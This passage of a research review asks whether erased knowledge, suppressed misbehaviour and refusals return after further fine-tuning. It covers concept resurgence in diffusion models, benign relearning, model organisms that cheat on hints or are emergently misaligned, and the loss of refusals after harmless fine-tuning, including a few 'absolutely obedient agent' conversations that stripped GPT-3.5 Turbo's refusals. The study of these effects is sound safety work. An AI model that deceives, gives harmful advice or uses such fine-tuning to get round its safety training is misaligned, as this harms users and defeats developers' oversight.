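The reason is that many settings of the weights satisfy the relearned associations, and the original setting is one of them. In a network with two weights, these settings form a line through the original point. Relearning moves the weights to the nearest point on that line, which can't be further from the original than the starting point was. In a network with n weights, relearning m associations removes the noise in m of the n dimensions. On average, the error on the remaining associations therefore falls by the fraction

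m/n.

Relearning 90 out of 100 associations removes 90 percent of the error on the other 10 if the network has 100 weights, but only 9 percent if it has 1,000. Unlike the improvement in Harvey and Stone's experiment, this gain persists when training is complete.

If the network learns a new set of associations instead of relearning an old one, the original weights may not satisfy the new set. Stone and Jupp prove that the average gain is then smaller. Their formula has the same positive term, minus a penalty for the weight changes that the new associations require. The proof doesn't rule out a penalty larger than the positive term, so it doesn't guarantee that unrelated training will help.

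People show the relearning effect in some experiments but not in others. Stone and Jupp describe an experiment in which volunteers learned the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard and partly forgot them. When the volunteers relearned some of the positions, they also remembered more of the others.

The result reverses if the weights shrink towards zero instead of drifting at random. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, Stone and Jupp (2008) proved that relearning some associations then makes the others worse on average. They simulated a network with 100 inputs that had learned two sets of 50 associations. If all its weights shrink to 80 percent of their value, the average squared error per association is 0.04. Relearning one set roughly doubles the error on the other, to 0.08.

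The original weights had two parts. The first produced the right answers for the relearned set, and the second corrected its side effects on the other set. Shrinkage weakens both parts equally, but relearning restores only the first to full strength, so the side effects return without enough correction.

The same retraining can therefore strengthen or weaken a suppressed response, depending on how the weights reached their current values. The training that suppresses a behaviour in an AI model is not much like random drift or uniform shrinkage of the weights.

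### Erased clauses in logic networks

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, by Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), is about deliberate suppression. Unlearning is training or weight editing meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Their networks have two layers and decide whether a list of true and false variables satisfies a logical formula. A typical formula has four clauses, each requiring four particular variables to be true, and is satisfied if at least one clause holds. The first-layer weights show which variables belong together, so a researcher can see directly how the network stores a clause.

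Kodama and colleagues erased one or two clauses with each of three methods. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse to increase the network's error on the clause. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the clause, measures how the weights change, and applies the opposite change to the original. In distillation, a network with random starting weights learns to imitate the old one from data that exclude the clause.

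They then trained the networks again for up to 60 epochs. A clause counted as recovered once the network detected at least 80 percent of the cases that satisfied it. The table gives the median number of epochs that successful runs took to reach this level, with the share of runs that never reached it in brackets.

| Erasure method | Training on the erased clause | Training on other clauses with separate variables | Training on other clauses with some shared variables |
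|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 (0%) | 37 (54%) | 25 (17%) |
| Task vector | 10 (0%) | 14 (17%) | 6 (0%) |
| Distillation | 17 (0%) | none (100%) | 59 (94%) |

The figures in the first column are for clauses with separate variables.

Training on other clauses usually revived a clause erased with a task vector, and did so almost as fast as training on the clause itself. After gradient ascent, revival took several times as long and failed in more than half of the runs when the clauses shared no variables. After distillation, almost nothing returned.

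The difference in recovery matches what each method did to the weights. Gradient ascent and task vectors left the stored clauses almost unchanged, while the distilled network had built a new arrangement. A distilled network is close to a control that never learned the clause, so its failure to recover suggests that the other networks still retained some of it. The control is imperfect, though, because distilled networks also failed to recover the clause within 60 epochs when the training data included it alongside the others. They may have been slow to learn anything new.

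Small image classifiers provide a better control. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) removed the influence of some unusual aeroplane pictures and then trained the networks only on the remaining pictures. Accuracy on the removed pictures rose from about 50 percent to nearly 100 percent. In a control network that had never seen those pictures, accuracy stayed at 50 percent.

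Kodama and colleagues also asked how the lost clause comes back. Erasure might be so shallow that almost any small change to the weights undoes it. Alternatively, the new training might reverse the erasure specifically. To find out, they compared two changes in the weights that store a clause, the one needed to undo the erasure and the one that the later training actually made. The parallel fraction is

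length of the part of the later change that lies along the first / total length of the later change.

This measure is 1 if the later training moved the weights exactly along the line of the erasure, and 0 if it moved them at right angles to that line. When training on other clauses followed task-vector erasure, the averages were between 0.96 and 1.00. After gradient ascent, they were 0.98 or 0.99 for the erased clauses and between 0.77 and 0.99 for the rest.

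Random drift would not produce such numbers. Each clause involves only 4 to 8 weights per neuron, so a random change would score about 0.42 for 4 weights and 0.29 for 8. The results therefore favour directed reversal over Harvey and Stone's account, in which the new training moves the weights in a direction unrelated to the old task and only happens to bring them a little closer to its solution.

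The measure has two weaknesses. It ignores sign, so a change that deepened the erasure would also score 1, although this is unlikely to be the general explanation because the clause returned in most runs. Also, all the variables in a clause play the same role, so erasure probably lowers their weights together. Any later change that raises or lowers them together will score close to 1, even if it is unrelated to the erasure.

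The training data also limit what these results can show about a delay. The "unrelated" clauses were part of the formula that the network had originally learned, and Siddiqui's remaining pictures also came from the original training set. Both experiments are therefore closer to Hinton and Plaut's retraining on part of a forgotten set than to Harvey and Stone's new task. The original weights already suited this material, so it is not surprising that training on it moved the network back towards those weights. Erased knowledge also returns in large language models after fine-tuning on other data, but it is much harder to tell which data are new to those models.

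## Erased knowledge that returns after unrelated fine-tuning

Developers sometimes need to remove something from a large model, such as a celebrity's likeness from an image generator or a private fact from a language model. The surest way would be to train a new model without that data, but this is rarely affordable, so they change the existing model's weights instead. Customers may then fine-tune the model on data that seem unrelated to the erased material, and this later training can serve as the retention interval.

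### How erasure works in an image generator

A text-to-image diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current image and removes some of it. The prompt steers these estimates, mainly through cross-attention layers, which link words to parts of the picture.

Erasure methods interfere with this steering in different ways. ESD fine-tunes the network until a prompt with the celebrity's name produces the same noise estimate as an empty prompt, so the name no longer steers the output. UCE calculates a change to the cross-attention weights, without training, so that the name has the same effect as a more general phrase, such as "a celebrity". MACE combines a calculated edit with fine-tuning.

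To check the erasure, researchers prompt the model for the erased item and use an image classifier to count how often it appears. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) describes a limitation of this check. A model that can no longer draw dogs passes, but so does one that can still draw them and only fails to when the prompt mentions a dog.

### Celebrities, cars and golf balls

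In *Unstable Unlearning* (October 2024), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues tested how well erasure lasts in two versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022. A later version of the paper covers seven erasure methods. In one experiment, they erased 100 celebrities and then fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. In another, they erased cars, ships and birds and fine-tuned on pictures of things such as trout, roses and oak trees. They call the return of an erased item "concept resurgence". For the older version of Stable Diffusion, the table gives the percentage of test pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased item.

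| Method | Celebrities before fine-tuning | Celebrities after | Objects before fine-tuning | Objects after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| SHS | 7.5 | 89.3 | 39.9 | 99.9 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

EraseDiff is the clearest case, because the celebrities and objects had practically vanished before they came back. SalUn had hardly erased the objects, so we can learn little about recovery from its second pair of figures. Almost nothing returned after UCE. Erased objects also appeared when they weren't requested, such as a car in response to a request for an airplane, but in fewer than 1 percent of prompts.

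More of the erased knowledge returned with more fine-tuning. In a smaller test, Suriyakumar and colleagues erased ten celebrities with MACE. After only 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 pictures, the classifier recognised the erased celebrities in 12 percent of the test pictures, and the figure rose with more steps. When they fixed the number of steps at 1,000 and varied the number of pictures, the figure was 16 percent with 50 pictures and rose with more. Only the number of steps resembles the length of a delay, because adding pictures at a fixed number of steps makes the training more varied without making it longer.

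The study has no control model that never saw the celebrities. For faces, one is hardly necessary, because a network can't learn what an eleventh person looks like from pictures of ten others, so the likeness must have survived in the weights. But the fine-tuning pictures had prompts such as "A portrait of [name]", and the test used the same phrase with the erased names, so training may have repaired a general link between that phrase and a recognisable face.

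Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, for a simplified linear diffusion model. Let C be the set of directions in which the erased concept lies and S the set of directions in which fine-tuning pushes the weights. According to their proof, the part of the push that falls within C has a size of at least

2 √(1 − α) √γ,

where 1 − α is the share of noise in the picture and γ measures the overlap between S and C. They conclude that any overlap at all makes some return inevitable. The formula supports less than that. Because γ is the smallest overlap that any direction in S has with C, it is zero as soon as one of those directions is at right angles to C, and the formula then guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes that erasure left no trace of the concept. A network that had never learned the concept would satisfy this assumption equally well, so the formula describes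 new learning at least as much as recovery.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, tracked the return stage by stage. They erased golf balls from Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned it on ten other concepts, one after another, with 50 pictures each. They started with the concepts closest in meaning, such as golf clubs and tees, and moved towards more distant ones, such as yoga mats and piano keyboards. They used a classifier to screen the training pictures for golf balls.

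*The Illusion of Unlearning* reports that after ESD erased golf balls, they appeared in none of the test pictures. They appeared in 34 percent after fine-tuning on four concepts, 53 percent after seven and 54 percent after all ten. With SalUn, the figures were 0, then 35, 53 and 46 percent. Fewer golf balls again returned with UCE, which reached 11 percent after all ten concepts. Receler, a method that adds small trained modules to the network, ended at 4 percent.

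Several accounts of delay in animals predict a return that grows and then levels off. In this design, however, the amount of training and its distance from golf increased together. Most of the return came during training on the concepts nearest to golf, and the three most distant ones added nothing. Running the list in the opposite order would have shown whether the amount or the distance mattered.

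Closeness in meaning may also be the wrong measure for an image generator. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) repeated the golf-ball test and tried to delay the return. They gave the erased model extra training that avoided changing the directions in weight space used by a chosen set of neighbouring concepts. Without this training, golf balls returned at checkpoint 1, on a scale from 0 to 9. They returned at checkpoint 2 when the neighbours were other sports balls, and at checkpoint 4 when the neighbours were small, round things such as pearls, marbles and eggs. The network seems to represent golf balls as more similar to these small, round things than to other sports balls.

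That comparison used one object and one erasure method, and with a second method the choice of neighbours made no difference. Results also vary a lot between laboratories. After erasure with UCE but before any fine-tuning, golf balls still appeared in 80 percent of Aladawi and colleagues' test pictures, but in only 1 percent of George and colleagues' pictures.

### Names that a language model had forgotten

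Researchers use the term "benign relearning" for the return of erased content in a language model after fine-tuning on harmless data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem using four datasets. D is the full training set, F is the part of D that the model should forget, and T is the part of F that the test asks about. R is the later fine-tuning data, which shares no examples with T.

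Erasure succeeds if the model then behaves like one trained on the same data without the erased material. That retrained model also serves as the control, because it never learned the material. Researchers study misbehaviour with the same sequence of suppression, further training and repeated testing, as in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026).

Yoon and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They used gradient ascent and two other methods to erase what it knew about ten of these authors, and tested whether it could still give their full names. An answer counted only if it contained the exact name.

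The experiment compared two versions of R for the later fine-tuning. One contained questions about the ten authors' birthplaces, genres or awards, so it shared a subject with the erased names. The other shared only their form, with questions that asked for the full names of authors the model was supposed to remember. The table shows how many erased names came back.

| Fine-tuning steps | Same subject | Same form | Retrained control, either version |
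|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The control makes this stronger evidence than the image experiments. The retrained model never produced any of the names, so the names the erased model produced must have come from something that erasure left in its weights. With only ten authors to forget, the drop from 80 to 70 percent is about one name, too small a difference to mean much.

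Fine-tuning on other authors' names brings back the erased names because it restores the opening words that many of the answers share, roughly "The full name of the author is". Training against these answers can make all of them less likely at once by suppressing that opening, and Yoon and colleagues found that it suppressed the opening more than the names. When they supplied the opening themselves, the model gave the right erased name about 90 percent of the time, without further training.

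Measurements inside other networks also suggest that erasure is shallow. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), erasure mainly affected a network's last layers, which turn the internal result into words, and hardly changed the first two thirds. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* attributes the apparent success of many erasure methods to a mismatch between a network's internal features and the final layer that uses them.

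If shared wording makes erasure easier to reverse, varying the wording should make erasure last longer. Yoon and colleagues rephrased the name questions in different styles before erasure. After 50 steps of erasure with these questions, none of the names returned during the later fine-tuning.

They also trained the model to refuse or to say "I don't know" when asked about the ten authors. The names disappeared sooner than with gradient ascent, but came back almost completely within a few steps of fine-tuning. Training a substitute answer therefore suppressed the names less durably than gradient ascent did, contrary to what Rajagopal and Polk's simulation of counterconditioning would suggest.

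### What counts as unrelated

By topic, the version of R with questions about the ten authors related to the erased names would count as related, and the version with questions about other authors would count as unrelated. Their effects on the model were the opposite of what those labels suggest. A definition of "unrelated" therefore has to refer to what the data do to the weights.

A short calculation provides one. Let g be the gradient of the error on the fine-tuning data, meaning the direction in weight space in which that error rises fastest, and let h be the gradient of the error on the erased fact. A training step of size η moves the weights by −ηg. To a first approximation, it changes the error on the erased fact by

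−η g·h = −η |g| |h| cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. At 90 degrees, the step does nothing for the erased fact. At 84 degrees, the cosine is about 0.1, so if the gradients are equally long, each step on the harmless data helps the erased fact a tenth as much as a step on the fact itself. Over many steps this can add up, although the angle changes as training proceeds.

Yoon and colleagues found this cosine much higher for questions of the same form than for questions on the same subject, with all three erasure methods. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a theory of benign relearning based on a similar coupling between datasets, but the theory covers only knowledge a model acquired in fine-tuning, not pretraining.

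Both versions of R also came from the data that the model had originally learned, as did the "unrelated" clauses in Kodama's two-layer networks. To avoid this, Yoon and colleagues used a language model that knew Harry Potter from pretraining. After erasure, they fine-tuned it on newly written questions about Frodo, Sherlock Holmes and other characters, worded like the erased ones. Its scores on ten Harry Potter questions rose, in some runs to the original level or above. Fine-tuning on passages about Harry Potter himself had little effect, although the passages contained full or partial answers to five of the questions.

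The Harry Potter result is less secure than the one with invented authors, because another language model graded the answers and there was no control model that was not trained on the books. Some of the improvement could come from the model regaining its tendency to answer such questions at all.

In a separate comparison, paragraphs of "Lorem ipsum", the Latin-like filler that designers use, restored about as much of the erased Harry Potter material as passages about Harry Potter did. Yoon and colleagues also attribute this to similar form, because the filler and the passages had nearly equal scores for similarity to trivia questions, 0.18 and 0.19. But the score is based on the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Since it is nearly the same for filler and English prose, it probably doesn't measure sentence structure, and the effect of the filler still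 needs an explanation.

The shared part may also lie in the suppression itself. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) proposes that erasing two things together creates an "inhibitor" that acts on both, so relearning one switches the inhibitor off and releases the other. On this view, relearning the ten authors' birthplaces should have brought back their names, because the model had to forget both. It did not, which suggests that any shared inhibitor depended on the wording of the questions rather than the person they were about.

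Palit and colleagues found a related result in their small network, where old facts collapse and then return while the network learns new ones. When the questions had less in common, the collapse was weaker and the recovery disappeared.

Overlap of this kind would make fine-tuning more like a partial reminder than a delay, similar to the visit to the shock chamber that revived rats' fear of an extinguished tone. Recovery that grows with the number of fine-tuning steps, as in the celebrity test, could come from either a reminder or a delay, because the effect of repeated weak reminders would also grow.

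The comparison between same subject and same form is more informative because the number of steps was equal. After 47 steps, one kind of training had restored 70 percent of the names and the other none, so the number of steps alone did not determine how many names returned. But 47 steps is few compared with the 1,000 in the celebrity experiment. The case for training as a stand-in for time would be much stronger if names also returned after thousands of steps on data whose gradient was almost perpendicular to theirs, and the retrained control still produced none.

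## Suppressed misbehaviour under further training

Habits such as cheating on a task or giving harmful advice are harder to track than an erased name, which either appears in an answer or doesn't. A model can have such habits to different degrees, and may have had them to some extent from the start. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, the closest existing test of spontaneous recovery for misbehaviour, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained two such habits into language models, suppressed the habits, and then trained the models on other material.

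### Two models trained to misbehave

A "model organism" is a model that researchers train to show a particular fault so that they can study it. The first one cheated on multiple-choice exams. Its training set had 2,000 questions with written-out reasoning, and 80 percent of them began with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. The hint might be a professor's opinion, a piece of grading code, a data field or a system note. The reasoning for these questions mentioned the hint partway through and ended with the wrong option.

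To measure the habit, He and colleagues gave the model 200 new questions, each with and without a hint. The hint-following rate is

right answers that the hint turned into the planted wrong answer / all right answers without a hint.

The rate was 70.3 percent for the organism made from GPT-OSS-20B, a model with about 20 billion weights. Before this training, the model's rate was 26.1 percent, so it already relied on some of the hints.

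The second organism was GPT-OSS-20B fine-tuned on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. It became broadly misaligned, giving harmful answers even to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting expired medicines to a user who felt bored. Researchers call broad misalignment that results from narrow training "emergent misalignment". Another language model judged 29.5 percent of the organism's answers to eight open-ended questions misaligned, compared with about 1.5 percent for the original model.

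### Training the habits away

He and colleagues compared several ways to suppress the habits. For hint-following, supervised suppression trained the model on 1,000 new questions with misleading hints, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote four answers to each question and received a reward of +1 for the right option and −1 for the planted one. Training made the higher-reward answers more likely.

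Once a model usually answers well, it seldom begins a bad answer, so reinforcement learning gives it little practice in abandoning one. The researchers' own method, Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), provides this practice by cutting off a bad answer from the organism at a random point and having the model continue from there. Only the continuation earns a reward and changes the weights.

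PEARL compares continuations only with others from the same starting point. If r is the reward for a continuation, its advantage is

A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose one of four continuations reaches the right answer and the other three give the planted answer. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the successful continuation has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. Training therefore strongly reinforces the continuation that recovered from the bad beginning.

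The broadly misaligned organism had no particular hint to train against. To suppress its misbehaviour, He and colleagues used reinforcement learning on 500 general safety questions with helpful, harmless answers. A language model scored each answer, and that score was the reward.

### Relearning from the bad data

In one follow-up test, He and colleagues retrained the suppressed models on the data that had created the organisms, which amounts to reacquisition. After 2,000 examples of hint-following, the rate in GPT-OSS-20B rose to 35.5 percent for the model suppressed with supervised training, 36.3 percent for the one suppressed with reinforcement learning and 21.8 percent for the one suppressed with PEARL. These figures show how easily each model relearned the habit, which matters if an attacker might retrain it, but they don't show what happens during a delay.

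The speed of reacquisition can still give a clue about whether the old learning survived, because a model that retains some of it might relearn faster than a model learning for the first time. But the organism with supervised suppression became broadly misaligned more slowly than the untouched model. Its misalignment rate reached 7.2 percent after 2,000 examples of insecure code and 14.8 percent after 18,000, compared with 13.3 and 26.5 percent for the untouched model. This doesn't prove that the old learning was gone, since the safety examples may have made misalignment harder to learn.

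Misalignment can also appear to return while the bad training is still going on. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, fine-tuned a model on incorrect financial advice and tried to stop it from becoming broadly misaligned. They first identified 20 internal features, meaning directions in the network's internal numbers, that could raise or lower misalignment. They then added a penalty to the training objective:

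total loss = error on the financial advice + λ × penalty.

The penalty is zero until one of the features moves past its original-model value in the harmful direction, and then grows with the square of the excess. The number λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, about 40 percent of answers to general questions were misaligned after one pass through the data. A strong penalty reduced this to 2.8 percent but made more answers incoherent. Misalignment rose again with more passes, reaching about 32 percent after two passes with λ at 3,000.

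This is not spontaneous recovery, although Ustaomeroglu and Qu describe it as misalignment that "re-emerges". The model received bad advice throughout, and the penalty hindered acquisition rather than suppressing a response the model had already learned. A comparable experiment with rats would keep pairing the tone with shocks while a drug slowed the learning.

Their further tests suggest that the model learned the same behaviour through other features. They found new features in the same layer that could also produce misalignment, and when they penalised these as well, misalignment stayed lower. The growth in misalignment over training steps therefore reflects more exposure to bad advice and more training in which the model could learn to get around the penalty.

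### Six thousand unrelated examples

The other follow-up test resembles a retention interval. He and colleagues trained the suppressed models on 3,000 mathematics problems and 3,000 programming problems, all with worked solutions. The problems contained no planted hints, and the training did not reward hint-following. The table shows hint-following rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

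| Suppression method | GPT-OSS-20B before | GPT-OSS-20B after | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6 | 12.4 | 74.8 | 5.2 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

In GPT-OSS-20B, hint-following rose after all three methods. Each rise was more than twice the standard deviation between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain them, but the rises were small in absolute terms. The model answered slightly more than half of the 200 questions correctly without a hint, so after supervised suppression the typical number of answers changed by a hint rose from about 7 to about 12.

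PEARL ended with the lowest rate of following hints, mainly because it started with the lowest. The odds of following a hint (the probability of following it divided by the probability of not following it) roughly doubled in all three cases. PEARL suppressed the habit more thoroughly than the other methods, but the results don't show that its suppression wore off proportionally more slowly.

The result for Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, is a reason not to treat the unrelated examples as merely a delay. Reinforcement learning without preparatory supervised training had failed on this model. It left a hint-following rate of 74.8 percent, higher than the organism's 71.9, and the model answered only about 1 percent of the questions with hints correctly. After the mathematics and programming examples, the rate was 5.2 percent and the model answered about half of the questions correctly, with or without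 hints.

This is also far below the untouched Qwen3-4B's 19.8 percent. The worked solutions may themselves teach a model to rely on its own reasoning. The three versions of Qwen3-4B started between 1.6 and 74.8 percent and all ended between 4.0 and 5.2 percent, as if the new training pulled them towards about the same level.

The same could be true of GPT-OSS-20B. If this training tends to bring that model's rate to about 12 percent, the rate would rise towards 12 percent in a suppressed version and fall towards it in an untouched one. The rise would then have nothing to do with the learning that created the organism. Training an untouched copy on the same 6,000 examples would test this, but the experiment did not include that control.

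He and colleagues also report the rates only before and after the unrelated training, so we don't know whether hint-following grew steadily with the number of examples. It could have jumped at the start and then stayed level or declined, as the recovery in Harvey and Stone's small networks did.

The worked solutions may have resembled the original training more than their subject suggests. Both consist of problems followed by step-by-step reasoning and an answer. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment with invented authors, a shared format like this was enough to bring back erased names.

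Broad misalignment, in contrast, changed little. During the unrelated training, it fell from 3.6 to 0.9 percent in the model with supervised suppression. In four versions trained with reinforcement learning or PEARL, it started below 1 percent and changed by only about one answer in 800.

This is encouraging for developers but weak evidence against spontaneous recovery, because half of the unrelated examples were solutions to programming problems. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had already found that training on correct code can remove emergent misalignment. A version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code gave only 0.1 percent misaligned answers after 35 steps with four examples of correct code each. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 percent of answers misaligned. The unrelated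 examples may therefore have further suppressed the broadly misaligned organism's misbehaviour.

### The implanted habit or the original tendency

The rise in hint-following after suppression could mean that the implanted habit was coming back, or that the model was returning to its original tendency to follow hints. GPT-OSS-20B already followed 26.1 percent of the hints before He and colleagues taught it to cheat. This ambiguity doesn't arise when a rat starts freezing at a tone again after extinction, because rats don't normally freeze at a harmless tone until it has been paired with a shock.

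How large the recovery looks depends on which of these we compare it with. The share of the lost ground that a model regains is

(rate after − rate before) / (reference rate − rate before).

If the drop is measured from the organism's 70.3 percent, the model regained 8 percent of it after supervised suppression, 9 percent after reinforcement learning and 3 percent after PEARL. If it is measured from the untouched model's 26.1 percent, the figures are 26, 30 and 9 percent. The final rate was below the untouched model's in every case, so the results can't rule out the less alarming explanation.

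Broad misalignment should help distinguish a return of the implanted habit from a return to the model's original behaviour, because the untouched model had hardly any of it. The rate would move towards 29.5 percent in the first case and stay near 1.5 percent in the second. It stayed low, which fits a return to original behaviour, but the correct programming solutions could have kept it low either way.

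The wording of the answers could be better evidence of whether renewed hint-following comes from the implanted habit or the model's original tendency. The organism was trained on answers with stock phrases, such as "Wait, I just noticed the hint says", inserted into otherwise normal reasoning. The implanted habit would be the more likely source if these phrases became more common again during unrelated training, and the original tendency would be if the model followed more hints without using them. An untouched copy given the same training would show how often such phrases appear without the implanted habit.

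### Whether misalignment comes from pretraining

Even the untouched GPT-OSS-20B has been post-trained as an assistant, and that training may be suppressing older behaviour from pretraining. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that emergently misaligned models are returning to this older behaviour. On his view, fine-tuning on insecure code teaches the model little that is new and instead weakens the effects of the training that made it a safe assistant.

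Giordani compared three versions of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights: the model after pretraining only, the finished assistant, and the assistant after fine-tuning on insecure code. He calculated the probability each version gave to a harmful reply about wanting to kill dangerous humans. It was much lower for the finished assistant than for the other two, which gave similar probabilities. When the models continued the words "I wish I could", the finished assistant favoured words such as "help", while the other two spread their probability more widely and included words such as "control" and "erase".

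He also looked at the networks' internal numbers while they processed insecure code. For each layer, let p, a and m be the average internal states of the pretrained, assistant and misaligned versions. Giordani measured their positions along the line from p to a. On a scale where the pretrained version is at 0 and the assistant at 1, the misaligned version is at

(m − p)·(a − p) / |a − p|².

In the early layers, the misaligned version was close to the assistant. In the deeper layers, it moved towards the pretrained version.

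A position on one line can't show that two models are alike in other respects. If p is at (0, 0), a at (1, 0) and m at (0.4, 3), the formula places m closer to p than to a, although m is about three units away from both. Giordani also took these measurements on insecure code, which he had trained the third version to write. The result shows that misaligned models lose something that distinguishes assistants from pretrained models, but not that they return to their pretrained state.

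Wang and colleagues' results are hard to explain by the erosion of safety training alone. They repeated their experiments with a version of GPT-4o that was trained to be helpful but had no training in refusing harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it gave harmful answers in a few narrow areas but was not broadly misaligned. After supervised fine-tuning on incorrect advice, it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version did. If misalignment came only from losing safety training, a model without that training should have been broadly misaligned from the start. Giordani could reply that this version had still been through other post-training, which might also suppress older behaviour.

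Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model learned to imitate in pretraining. To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal numbers into features people can often interpret. One feature was especially active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the internal numbers of normal GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned versions made them behave better. Because these interventions changed the behaviour, they are stronger evidence than a similarity between two models.

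Both explanations trace misalignment to pretraining, but they differ on which behaviour returns. A pretrained model can continue a text in the voice of a doctor, a comedian or a murderer, depending on what came before. Giordani's account predicts that a misaligned model will behave like the pretrained model in general, while Wang's predicts that it will favour a few of the voices the pretrained model could produce.

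*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared misaligned and pretrained models question by question. On 320 questions about harmful behaviour, all seven misaligned models had harmlessness scores that differed significantly from the pretrained model's. The scores were still correlated, at 0.30 on average, but a linear relationship with the pretrained scores accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation between questions. The fine-tuning data also affected which questions produced harmful answers. If the misaligned models had simply returned to pretrained behaviour, the scores should have agreed more closely, although noise could have lowered the correlation.

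The persona explanation is also disputed. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found no general misalignment direction that transfers between models, and argue that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a change of persona. In their experiments, the closer a question's internal representation was to the average of the bad training data, the more likely the question was to elicit evil answers. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes instead that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. When answering questionnaires in character, the misaligned models in that study chose extreme ratings more often and were less consistent when they answered the same question again in the same role.

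### What quick realignment leaves behind

Wang and colleagues found signs that quick realignment leaves some misaligned learning in place. When they used health advice to realign the model they had trained on insecure code, the toxic persona feature became less active but did not return to its original level. This model also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one they realigned with correct code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour took much longer than 35 steps to decline, and some were still above their original level after 180 steps.

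*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) also reports a form of renewal, in which misalignment can survive training on 10,000 harmless examples and reappear when a prompt contains a cue from the bad training.

The speed of realignment is less certain. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-weight model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and it stayed aligned when they returned to the risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, and further training on risky advice made the realigned model misaligned again. Testers who use brief retraining to check whether suppression survives should therefore match the length and form of the examples, because the model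 may otherwise respond to those differences rather than to the content.

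## Loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Developers train almost every assistant they release to refuse harmful requests, and other people then fine-tune these assistants for their own purposes. This makes refusals a more natural test case than a model that researchers have taught to cheat. To compare this with extinction, we can treat compliance with any request as the response the model learned first, refusal training as the extinction that suppresses this response to harmful requests, and fine-tuning on harmless data as the retention interval.

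Real training follows this order only roughly. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares successive versions of OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion weights. On one benchmark, the pretrained version gave unsafe answers to 39.0 percent of harmful requests and the finished assistant to 3.9 percent. The drop fits the idea of suppression, but the pretrained version was far from complying with every request. The rate had already fallen to 3.0 percent after the first stage of post-training. This suggests that OLMo learned to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones at about the same time, whereas a rat finishes learning about the shock before extinction begins.

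### The first demonstration

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first demonstrated the loss of refusals in Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta or OpenAI prohibited, and counted an answer as harmful if GPT-4 gave it the highest score for harm. They fine-tuned both models on Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday instructions with answers. One pass through the data raised the share of harmful answers from 0.3 to 16.1 percent in Llama-2 and from 5.5 to 31.8 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

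They suggested two explanations. One was catastrophic forgetting, in which later training overwrites or masks an earlier skill. The other was that helpfulness and harmlessness are in tension, so training a model to be helpful makes it less harmless.

Another of their experiments supports the second explanation. They wrote ten harmless conversations in which the model introduced itself as an "absolutely obedient agent" and carried out innocent requests. After training on these conversations ten times, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 87.3 percent of the test requests. The original model gave none, even with the same standing instructions about obedience. Ten short conversations give the model practice in obeying but contain little new material that could displace an old skill.

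### A hundred harmless examples

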